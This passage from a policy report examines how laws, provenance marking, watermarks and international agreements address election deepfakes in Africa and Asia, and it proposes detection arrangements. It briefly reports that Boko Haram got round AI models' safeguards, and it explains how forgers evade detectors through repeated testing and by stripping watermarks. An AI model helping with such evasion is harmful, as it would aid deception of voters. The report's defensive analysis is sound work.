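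South Africa's Cybercrimes Act is clearer about sexual deepfakes because its definition of an intimate image includes simulated ones. The country's Electoral Act also makes it an offence to publish false information with intent to influence an election. Neither South African nor Nigerian law provides for detectors or forensic staff, although a prosecutor may need both to prove that a recording is fake. The South African electoral commission's arrangement with platforms and the unit planned by its Nigerian counterpart are more relevant to detection than these offences are.

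African election officials also have common guidelines on digital and social media. In *The Election Year 2024 and Tech Policy Around the World*, Calabrese and Müller (2025) call these guidelines an important milestone but warn that non-binding rules need clear standards and real enforcement to work.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require platforms to look for AI-made content. Providers must add a visible or audible label to material that could mislead people, and hidden metadata that names the provider and gives the item a number. Platforms check uploads for the metadata. If they find none but the uploader declares that AI made the file, they label it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither but the platform detects signs of AI, it must label the file as suspected AI-generated content.

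China's system distinguishes between degrees of evidence, which India's rules do not. But it has a large gap, since a provider may supply a file without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility. The provider then keeps a record for at least six months. The rules apply to services in China, so they do not directly protect voters in Jakarta or Abuja.

### Do EU duties stop at the border?

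The EU's AI Act puts the main responsibility on the companies that make generators. Article 50, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires providers to mark AI-made output in a machine-readable form and requires professional users to disclose deepfakes (Kovalchuk, 2026, *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*). Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to meet the marking requirement, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

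Another part of the EU AI Act, which took effect on 2 December, bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover (Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The ban applies to systems sold or used in the EU, so it does not stop a company from offering the same tool only in Colombia or the Dominican Republic, where UNICEF found many child victims.

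A company outside Europe has to follow the AI Act if it offers its system in the EU, or if people there use the output. But the act gives a viewer in Lagos no right to a label on a deepfake. The code of practice for Article 50 also focuses on the EU. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) quotes the code's overall aim, which begins with improving "the functioning of the internal market". Although the code is voluntary, EU authorities have formally accepted it as a way to demonstrate compliance, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

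People outside Europe may still benefit. If a company builds marking into its generator for European customers, it may be cheaper to leave the marking on everywhere, and a fact-checker in Abuja could then read the mark. An early draft of the code also proposed that providers offer free tools for checking whether their own systems had made a file, which would add detection capacity wherever people could access them. But companies can restrict a safeguard to particular countries, as X did with part of its response to the Grok scandal.

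The Digital Services Act is more strictly limited to the EU. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, and lists marking deepfakes as a possible measure, but it covers only risks within the EU. Researchers who use the law to request platforms' internal data must also study risks there. Enforcement has been uneven even in Europe. Calabrese and Müller report that the European Commission took five member states to court in May 2025 for not properly setting up or empowering their national regulators.

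### How provenance marking works

India, China and the EU all rely on provenance marking because it lets the toolmaker record a file's origin, so others don't have to guess it later. The best-known open standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations.

1. The camera or AI tool calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the content.
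2. It writes the hash into a record with details such as the tool used and any edits.
3. It signs the record with a secret digital key, and a certificate identifies the key's owner.
4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and uses the certificate to check the signature.

If someone changes the picture or the record, the hashes no longer match or the signature becomes invalid, respectively. Another compatible tool can legitimately edit the file and add its own signed record, so the viewer can see the history. A valid signature proves who signed the file and that it has not changed since, but not that the scene was real, because someone could use a camera that signs its pictures to photograph a deepfake on a screen.

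A watermark is a pattern in the image or sound itself, too faint for people to notice. In a simple version for a picture with *N* pixels, a secret key assigns each pixel +1 or −1 at random, and the generator brightens the +1 pixels and darkens the −1 pixels by a small amount *a*. To find the mark, someone with the key subtracts the average brightness from each pixel's brightness, multiplies the result by that pixel's +1 or −1, and averages over all the pixels. This average should be close to *a* for a marked picture and close to zero for an unmarked one, with a typical random error of *s*/√*N*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the picture's brightness.

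Suppose the picture has a million pixels, *s* is 50 and *a* is 1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The typical error is then 0.05, so the mark is 20 times as large and almost impossible to miss. If compression removes 90% of the pattern, the mark is only twice the error, and about one unmarked picture in 44 would score that high by chance. Commercial watermarks use more robust patterns, but enough compression or editing can weaken those too.

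Both methods have an advantage for the Global South. A signature check works as well for a speech in Hausa as for one in English, regardless of the speaker's skin tone. False positives should also be rare. If all generators marked their output and the marks survived, much of the inequality between detectors would no longer matter.

### Where the marks fail

Many marks are lost when a messaging app re-encodes a picture or video. The app usually creates a new file without the original metadata, and even if the metadata were kept, the old hash would not match the new file. This is a serious weakness in Nigeria, Zambia and Brazil, where much political material travels through WhatsApp. A watermark is more likely to survive, and some watermarks carry a reference number that software can use to look up the lost record. This works only if the watermark is intact and the software can access the right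 database.

People who want to deceive can also choose a generator that adds no mark. Anyone with a suitable computer can run an open model and delete the code that marks its output. The EU can fine the company that released the model, but it can hardly find everyone who runs an altered copy. If, for example, 60% of fakes came with a mark and 30% of those marks survived, only 18% of fakes would be recognisable by their marks. Viewers might then trust the other 82% more, as some participants in the experiments on AI labels did with unlabelled posts.

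Marking authentic footage could again put people with cheap phones at a disadvantage. Google's Pixel 10, released in 2025, signs every photograph from its camera app, but most phones in use do not. If courts, editors or viewers come to expect a signature, a genuine video from an old phone will look suspicious.

A record of a file's origin can also expose the person who made it, because the time, location and device details that help authenticate footage of an abuse can lead the police to whoever filmed it. C2PA's standard does not require a name, but India's rules contain no comparable privacy protection, according to WITNESS. They require an identifier that points to the platform whose system produced the material, and the government could order the platform to link that identifier to a user's account. A human rights group that uses AI to subtitle a video of police violence might therefore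 attach a traceable identifier to the footage, and the rules bar platforms from letting anyone remove it.

WITNESS adds that the Indian identifier does not record what the AI changed, and that each platform can design its own format, which software in other countries may be unable to read. It recommends open standards such as C2PA's, though it isn't a neutral judge between standards because it helps lead C2PA's work. Its point about compatibility is still sound, because a clip that moves from an Indian platform to one in Bangladesh loses the benefit of its metadata if the second platform can't read it.

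### What international agreements commit

International agreements could in principle pay for detection in countries that cannot afford it. The table shows what the main ones offer.

| Agreement | Legal force | Money, tools or data for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Munich technology accord, 2024 | Voluntary, for the 2024 elections only | A general promise to develop tools |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Non-binding | None directly |
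| UN cybercrime convention, 2024 | Binding on states that ratify it, once 40 have done so | Training and technical help, with voluntary funding |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) work on media authenticity | Voluntary standards | Guidance on standards |
| New Delhi summit declaration, 2026 | Voluntary | A platform for sharing tools and benchmarks |

Twenty technology companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed the Munich accord in February 2024. They promised to develop technology against deceptive AI election content, try to detect it on their platforms, and be open about their policies. The accord set no minimum level of service for any country or language. The Brennan Center reviewed the accord a year later and credited the companies with some progress, but criticised the lack of compulsory reporting and independent checks, which left the signatories largely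 free to judge their own compliance.

Some money followed in May 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI announced a $2 million fund for work on AI and elections. Its recipients included International IDEA, which trains election officials around the world. The money is useful, but the fund was about an eighth of what Meta was spending on fact-checking each year.

The Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in September 2024, calls on technology companies to identify and label AI-made material, for instance with watermarks and certificates of authenticity. It also asks the UN Secretary-General for ideas on voluntary funding to help developing countries build AI capacity in general. A country could use such funding for detection, but the compact itself provides no money.

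The cybercrime convention has more legal weight. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, and more than 70 states signed, but few had ratified it by early 2026. Countries that join must criminalise online fraud, child sexual abuse material and the sharing of intimate images without consent. The last offence may not cover many deepfakes, because the convention defines an intimate image as a recording that was private when it was made. A computer-generated nude of a woman who never posed for one does not fit that definition well, although countries can pass wider laws.

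The convention's provisions on cooperation may be more useful. Police in one country could ask for electronic evidence held in another, which might help them find the maker of a fake. Under the convention, states should also consider giving one another training and technology, with particular attention to developing countries. A forensic laboratory in Abuja could benefit, but only if another state chose to pay. Human rights groups fear that governments will use the same powers to obtain data on critics.

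The ITU, a UN agency, works with the two main international standards bodies on ways to authenticate media. In 2025 their joint project published an overview of existing standards and advice for governments. Common standards could solve the incompatibility that WITNESS sees in India's rules, but companies may ignore them unless a law or a large customer requires compliance. Standards also would not provide recordings of Khmer speech or staff to examine those recordings.

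### The New Delhi summit

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the first in its series held in the Global South, and India's new rules took effect while it was under way. Detection was initially a priority on the Indian government's agenda, according to WITNESS's *Trust in What We See* (2026). About 90 countries and international organisations eventually endorsed the summit's declaration. The most relevant item in the declaration is the Trusted AI Commons, a platform for sharing technical resources, benchmarks and good practice. The platform could help a group like Thraets if it includes deepfake detectors and data from African countries, but the declaration does not oblige anyone to contribute these or to pay for the computing power to run the detectors.

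WITNESS welcomed the summit's attention to development and access to computing but criticised it for lacking a human rights framework. It wanted developers to share responsibility with platforms, open standards for provenance marking, honesty about the limits of detectors, and a substantive role for civil society. It also wanted transparency rules to focus on how people make and distribute synthetic media rather than on controlling what others may see. WITNESS pointed out that state branches of the ruling party in India, the summit's host, had published AI-made material aimed at minorities, so a government controlled by that party might not apply removal powers evenly.

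WITNESS published these objections before the summit produced its results, so they apply to the agenda and India's rules rather than the final declaration. The rules may have more influence than the declaration. At the closing press briefing, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said three countries, which he did not name, wanted to model their own framework on India's (Lokmat Times (2026)). If they copy the three-hour deadline and the compulsory checks but have no equivalent of India's research institutes or its Deepfakes Analysis Unit, platforms there will have to make faster decisions with even less local expertise.

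## What international arrangements could reduce the mismatch?

Existing agreements make spending on detection capacity voluntary, so a stronger arrangement would first have to decide who must pay. The main candidates are the companies that build AI generators, the platforms that carry deepfakes and the states that already have forensic expertise.

### Who owes what

The makers of generators sell products that make forgery cheap, while voters and fraud victims suffer much of the harm. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*, give a more practical reason to make the makers responsible for detection. As generators improve, outsiders find fewer traces in their output, so reliable detection will increasingly depend on mechanisms that makers build in.

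But when a forger runs an altered open model, there is nobody to bill, and the companies that cooperate could end up paying for harm they did not enable. Most uses of generators are also harmless. These are strong objections to making companies compensate every victim, but weaker objections to requiring them to identify their own output, which they can do at lower cost than anyone else.

Platforms profit from their users' attention, including the attention that deepfakes attract. Benabid (2026) reports in *Disinformation in the Age of "AI" in Africa* that Facebook had about 291 million users in Africa in 2025 and TikTok nearly 189 million. But if a platform's duty to protect users is proportional to the profit it makes from them, the duty is smallest where people most need help. Suppose a platform earns $5 a year from each user and owes 1% of that for protection. Ten million users would provide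 $500,000 for protection, enough for a small team. A language with 200,000 users would provide $10,000, which might not pay for one moderator. It would be better to make safety a condition of offering the service, just as a bus company must maintain the brakes even on its least profitable route. The platform could still respond by leaving the smallest markets.

The case for a duty on states is weaker. Having forensic laboratories does not make Britain responsible for a fake that a Nigerian party makes about its rival. Benabid cites research showing that domestic politicians play a central part in misleading content in many African countries. A foreign government that said whether a candidate's leaked phone call was real might also seem to be interfering in the election.

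Iradukunda appeals to self-interest, arguing that because companies sell the same AI models worldwide, a failure in one country is an early warning for others. Her main example is a July 2026 report that the terrorist group Boko Haram had got round the safeguards of several leading models. Knott and colleagues add that states which require detection arguably have some responsibility for providing the infrastructure. These arguments support paying for equipment and training while leaving the verdicts to local experts. However, governments seem readier to spend at home. *UK plans information defence centre as AI deepfake threat grows* (McConvey, 2026) describes British plans for a national centre to detect and disrupt information attacks by hostile states.

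WITNESS's *Synthetic Media, Generative AI and Deepfakes* asks for "firm responsibility across the AI, tech, and information pipeline". That is fair, but each party can easily neglect a duty that everyone shares, so an agreement would have to assign specific tasks.

### Free detectors from the makers of generators

Knott and colleagues want laws requiring developers to demonstrate a reliable detector for a generator's output before releasing the generator to the public. Developers would have to test the detector on material absent from its training, and anyone could then use it free of charge. The idea first appeared in GPAI's *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (2023), which gives the personal views of experts involved in the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, rather than the body's policy. California has since passed a law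 that similarly requires companies to provide public detectors, according to *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking. If companies do not restrict those detectors to Californians, fact-checkers in Abuja could use them too.

The developer could choose the detection method. Besides watermarks, Knott and colleagues suggest a private log of everything the generator produces. When a user submits a suspicious item, the detector searches the log for a close match, much as plagiarism software does. Researchers had already demonstrated this for text. A log of speech could work as well for Hausa as for English, provided the search still recognised a clip after several rounds of compression. The developer would then hold a record of everything its users had created, which police might demand.

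A developer can build a detector only for its own watermark, as Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* points out, so users would need one website that queries all the detectors. Knott and colleagues suggest that a company, a non-profit, an international regulator or the makers themselves could run it. But false positives add up. If the website queries 20 detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of authentic files, and their errors are independent, the share of authentic files with at least one false alarm is

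1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18,

or 18%. To keep the combined rate at 1%, each detector could wrongly flag only about one authentic file in 2,000.

Such a website would give faster and more accurate verdicts on fakes from well-known generators. It would help less when opponents call a politician's authentic recording a deepfake, because the absence of a match shows only that the participating detectors did not recognise the file. Brookings expects watermarks to be of limited use when the stakes are high.

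Knott and colleagues do not estimate what detectors would cost. They suggest that model makers could recover some of the cost through advertising, that small companies could adapt open-source detectors, and that states could fund research. Makers also need detectors to filter generated content out of their training data, since a model can deteriorate if developers repeatedly train it on its own output.

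### Local speech and face datasets

The makers' detectors would miss fakes from unmarked open models, so fact-checkers would still need ordinary detectors that work on local speech and faces. Benabid warns against spending on imported detectors that are poorly suited to local conditions. CIVICUS recommends shared open datasets in local languages, and regional hubs where universities, technical specialists and grassroots groups would build tools together.

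A Nigerian university, for example, could pay speakers of Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo to record themselves on their own phones and forward the recordings through WhatsApp. With the speakers' consent, researchers would then clone their voices to produce matching fakes. A board with local members would decide who could use the collection. Training detectors on these recordings and fakes would improve their accuracy, perhaps substantially, as local training data did in the experiment with six Asian languages.

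Neither CIVICUS nor WITNESS gives a price. Paying 500 speakers in each of ten languages an assumed $30 each would cost $150,000. Staff and storage would cost extra, and someone would have to add fakes from new generators every year.

The licence matters as much as the recordings. A ban on commercial use stops companies from exploiting donated voices, but it also keeps those voices out of the commercial detectors that many newsrooms use. The board could instead let companies train on the collection if they give local fact-checkers free access to the resulting detectors.

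### Regional forensic centres

WITNESS (2021) called for a standing group of forensic experts who could take urgent cases, and mentioned a proposal by the technology researcher Aviv Ovadya for an International Media Authenticity Council. WITNESS's own rapid-response service relies on volunteers. A regional centre with paid staff could promise, for instance, a first opinion within six hours and a full report within two days.

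Keeping that promise would be hardest just before elections. Suppose a case takes eight hours of expert time, so two full-time experts finish ten cases a week. If 30 cases arrive in each of the last three weeks of a campaign, 60 will be unfinished on polling day. The centre would need six experts in those weeks, but only two for most of the year. Countries that vote at different times could share the extra staff, although the centre would still need people who spoke each country's languages. The main gain would be speed, which was more valuable than accuracy in the earlier worked example.

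The network of electoral commissions in ECOWAS, West Africa's economic bloc, is one possible host because it already works on the subject. International IDEA's *As democracy goes digital* describes a workshop on protecting elections that International IDEA and the network held in Abuja in August 2025 with EU support. But electoral commissions are poor judges of recordings that accuse them, as the fabricated Atiku audio did. A university or a coalition of fact-checkers would be a safer choice.

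Some governments prefer national arrangements. *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes* (Whitehead, 4 December 2026) reports one such proposal by a Kenyan government committee. A national body may be quicker to set up, but it can't borrow staff from countries that are not holding elections.

A centre's verdicts would still have to reach the public. CIVICUS recommends networks of people whom audiences already trust, such as community radio hosts and editors, equipped with ready-made scripts for corrections and agreed channels for alerting platforms. These networks would improve the last steps between the posting of a deepfake and action against it, where forensic experts can do little.

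### Disclosure of moderators in every country

CIVICUS wants platforms to employ moderators in each country who are fluent in its languages, and to assign a dedicated team to every national election. After the vote, platforms would publish what synthetic media they had detected, what they did about it and how long they took. Annual public scorecards would grade platforms on coverage, speed and transparency. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights took a smaller step in March 2025, calling on civil society groups, regulators and African technology companies to monitor platforms' performance together, according to ISS African Futures.

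Extending the EU's staffing disclosures to every country would probably cost the largest platforms little, since they already compile such figures for Europe. A worldwide version should count the hours moderators work in each language, to avoid the double counting in the European reports. It should also give the error rate of automated moderation in each language.

Disclosure could put pressure on platforms to improve human review and action, but it does not by itself add moderators. TikTok's EU moderation staff shrank sharply while the company was publishing its staff numbers. Propagandists could also learn from the figures which languages have no moderators. In-country teams carry a different risk, since a government can threaten them more easily than staff abroad.

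### Incident reporting that covers Africa

Iradukunda, a researcher at the ILINA Program who works on AI governance in the Global South, asks local journalists, researchers and civil society groups to document incidents and submit them to the AI Incident Database. She wants African governments to set up national monitoring, and foreign funders to support local groups and cross-border sharing of records. This sharing could use existing links between national AI safety institutes. South African voters can already use the Real411 platform to report political content they suspect is AI-made, according to DW.

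Better records would help funders decide where to put datasets and forensic centres, although they would not show whether a particular clip is fake. The database has so few contributors now that adding a few paid ones might make a visible difference, but Iradukunda does not estimate the cost.

African totals would then rise, at first mainly because recording had improved, and officials might mistake the rise for a wave of deepfakes. Compilers would also have to protect victims of sexual deepfakes, who could be harmed again if a public entry identified them.

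### The TRIED benchmark

Anyone who funds or buys a detector needs a way to judge it. WITNESS designed TRIED for this purpose. According to anlen and Wojciak, it draws on cases that WITNESS's specialists analysed between March 2023 and April 2025, and on interviews with those specialists and the fact-checkers they helped. The table lists TRIED's six criteria, with an example question a buyer could ask about each.

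| Criterion | Example of a buyer's question |
|---|---|
| Performance in real conditions | How often is the detector wrong about noisy or compressed files? |
| Transparency and explainability | Which part of the file led to the result, and which languages can the detector not handle? |
| Accessibility | What does it cost, does it work offline, and what happens to uploaded files? |
| Fairness | Are the results equally accurate for different languages and skin tones? |
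| Durability | When did the developer last update it, and who pays for updates? |
| Fit with other verification methods | What can a fact-checker do with an inconclusive result? |

A newsroom could compare suppliers' answers before signing a contract. A regulator could require suppliers to provide the answers, with evidence, before a public body bought a detector or a platform relied on one. WITNESS wants governments to build TRIED into regulation, and it wants standards bodies to set minimum requirements.

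The TRIED benchmark is a checklist that developers fill in themselves, whereas "benchmark" usually means a test that measures how several programs perform on the same files. Developers get three points for each "yes", two for a justified "to do" and one for a justified "no". anlen and Wojciak call a detector "truly effective" if it scores above 143 and "moderately effective" between 107 and 142.

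These points can mislead a buyer. The checklist has 62 statements for a detector that handles both audio and video. A developer who marked them all "to do", with a reason for each, would get 124 points and a rating of "moderately effective" without having met any of them. Another developer could answer "no" to the statements on price, language support, offline use and equal accuracy across groups, and still reach "truly effective" by answering "yes" to the rest. The checklist is useful, but a regulator should not treat the total as a safety rating.

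Buyers could make the missing measurement themselves. A coalition of fact-checkers might collect 300 authentic clips from local radio and WhatsApp groups and run them through each detector. If a detector wrongly flagged 10% of them, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points. That is precise enough to reject a bad detector, although the coalition would need a separate set of fakes to learn how many fakes each detector misses. The coalition should also insist on the right to publish each detector's results by name, which the contracts for the TrueMedia team's tests did not allow.

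### Open or closed detectors

Anyone with access to a detector can test a fake on it, alter the fake and try again. If each version has an independent 5% chance of passing, a forger who tries 50 versions has a 92% chance that at least one will pass. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (2021) gave its name to the resulting conflict between wide access and effectiveness. In *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology*, Stray, Ovadya and colleagues (2021) set out six levels of access, from the most open to the most closed:

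1. The source code, training data and working software.
2. Software that people run on their own computers.
3. An online service open to anyone.
4. A secured online service for vetted users.
5. Analysis on request by an allied group that has access.
6. Access for the developers only.

A secured service is probably the best default for fact-checkers, because its operator can spot someone submitting hundreds of similar files and suspend the account. Groups without an account could send files to one that has it. Vetting applicants is difficult, however. Participants in WITNESS's focus groups warned that outsiders may wrongly assume people trust a country's dominant media houses, or overlook those outlets' links to government.

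Restricting access to a detector also gives it only limited protection, because forgers can buy access to commercial detectors that small newsrooms struggle to afford. Strict rules may therefore exclude the newsrooms but not the forgers.

Users of a closed detection service can lose access if its owner raises prices or shuts down. When TrueMedia shut down, outsiders could keep using its technology only because it published its models and code. A donor could require the owner of a closed detector to deposit the code with a third party, which would release it to vetted groups if the service ended.

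### Governments, upkeep and privacy

Some governments that would receive donated detectors also benefit from deepfakes. A ruler whose supporters spread flattering fakes could test only the videos that embarrass him and publish only the results that suit him. Strict rules on deepfakes can also restrict speech, even where they work. CIVICUS concludes that Singapore's rules protected its elections but risked limiting free expression.

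Donors can reduce this danger by giving detectors to independent institutions, where journalists and opposition parties can submit files on the same terms as officials. They can also require those institutions to publish their reasons for each verdict. These conditions would not prevent a government from misusing a correct verdict, as in the case of the Tinubu voice notes.

Donated detectors also become less accurate as new generators appear, and users may not notice. Some fact-checkers told WITNESS that they overlook maintenance when they assess a detector. For this reason, anlen and Wojciak want developers to plan a detector's retirement before releasing it and to withdraw it if they stop maintaining it. They also report that some free or cheap services raised their prices after attracting many users. A donor therefore needs to budget for upkeep from the start. An endowment of about $2.5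 million, earning 4% a year after inflation, would provide $100,000 a year indefinitely.

Local datasets create a privacy problem because recordings that help a detector recognise authentic Hausa speech can also help a forger clone the speakers. Police could use a large collection of faces to identify protesters, a risk that anlen and Wojciak mention. If volunteers later withdraw their consent, nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded.

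The dataset's owner could keep the recordings on a secure server and let approved developers train detectors there without downloading the data. That would limit copying, but the owner would have to supply computing power, which groups like Thraets lack. Smaller research teams might also find the approval process too slow.

### The proposals compared

Nobody seems to have published full costs or timetables for these proposals, so the table gives rough judgements.

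| Proposal | Speed | Cost | Durability | Main risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free detectors from makers | Months under existing laws, years for an international rule | Moderate, mostly for makers | Good for major generators, poor for open models | Police demand logs of what users made |
| Local datasets | One to two years | Moderate | Recordings last, but fakes need yearly additions | Voice cloning and face recognition |
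| Regional forensic centres | One to two years | High, mostly salaries | Poor without long-term funding | Pressure from the host government |
| Disclosure of moderators | Months once a law requires it | Low | Good while the law remains in force | Propagandists target unmoderated languages |
| African incident reporting | Months | Low | Depends on paid local staff | Exposure of victims |

Nigeria votes early in 2027, and incident reporting is the only one of these arrangements that could expand much before then without new laws or institutions. Detector owners could also give vetted Nigerian fact-checkers free accounts immediately. For later elections, regional centres would probably do the most to speed up verdicts on disputed recordings, but they would need the most money each year.
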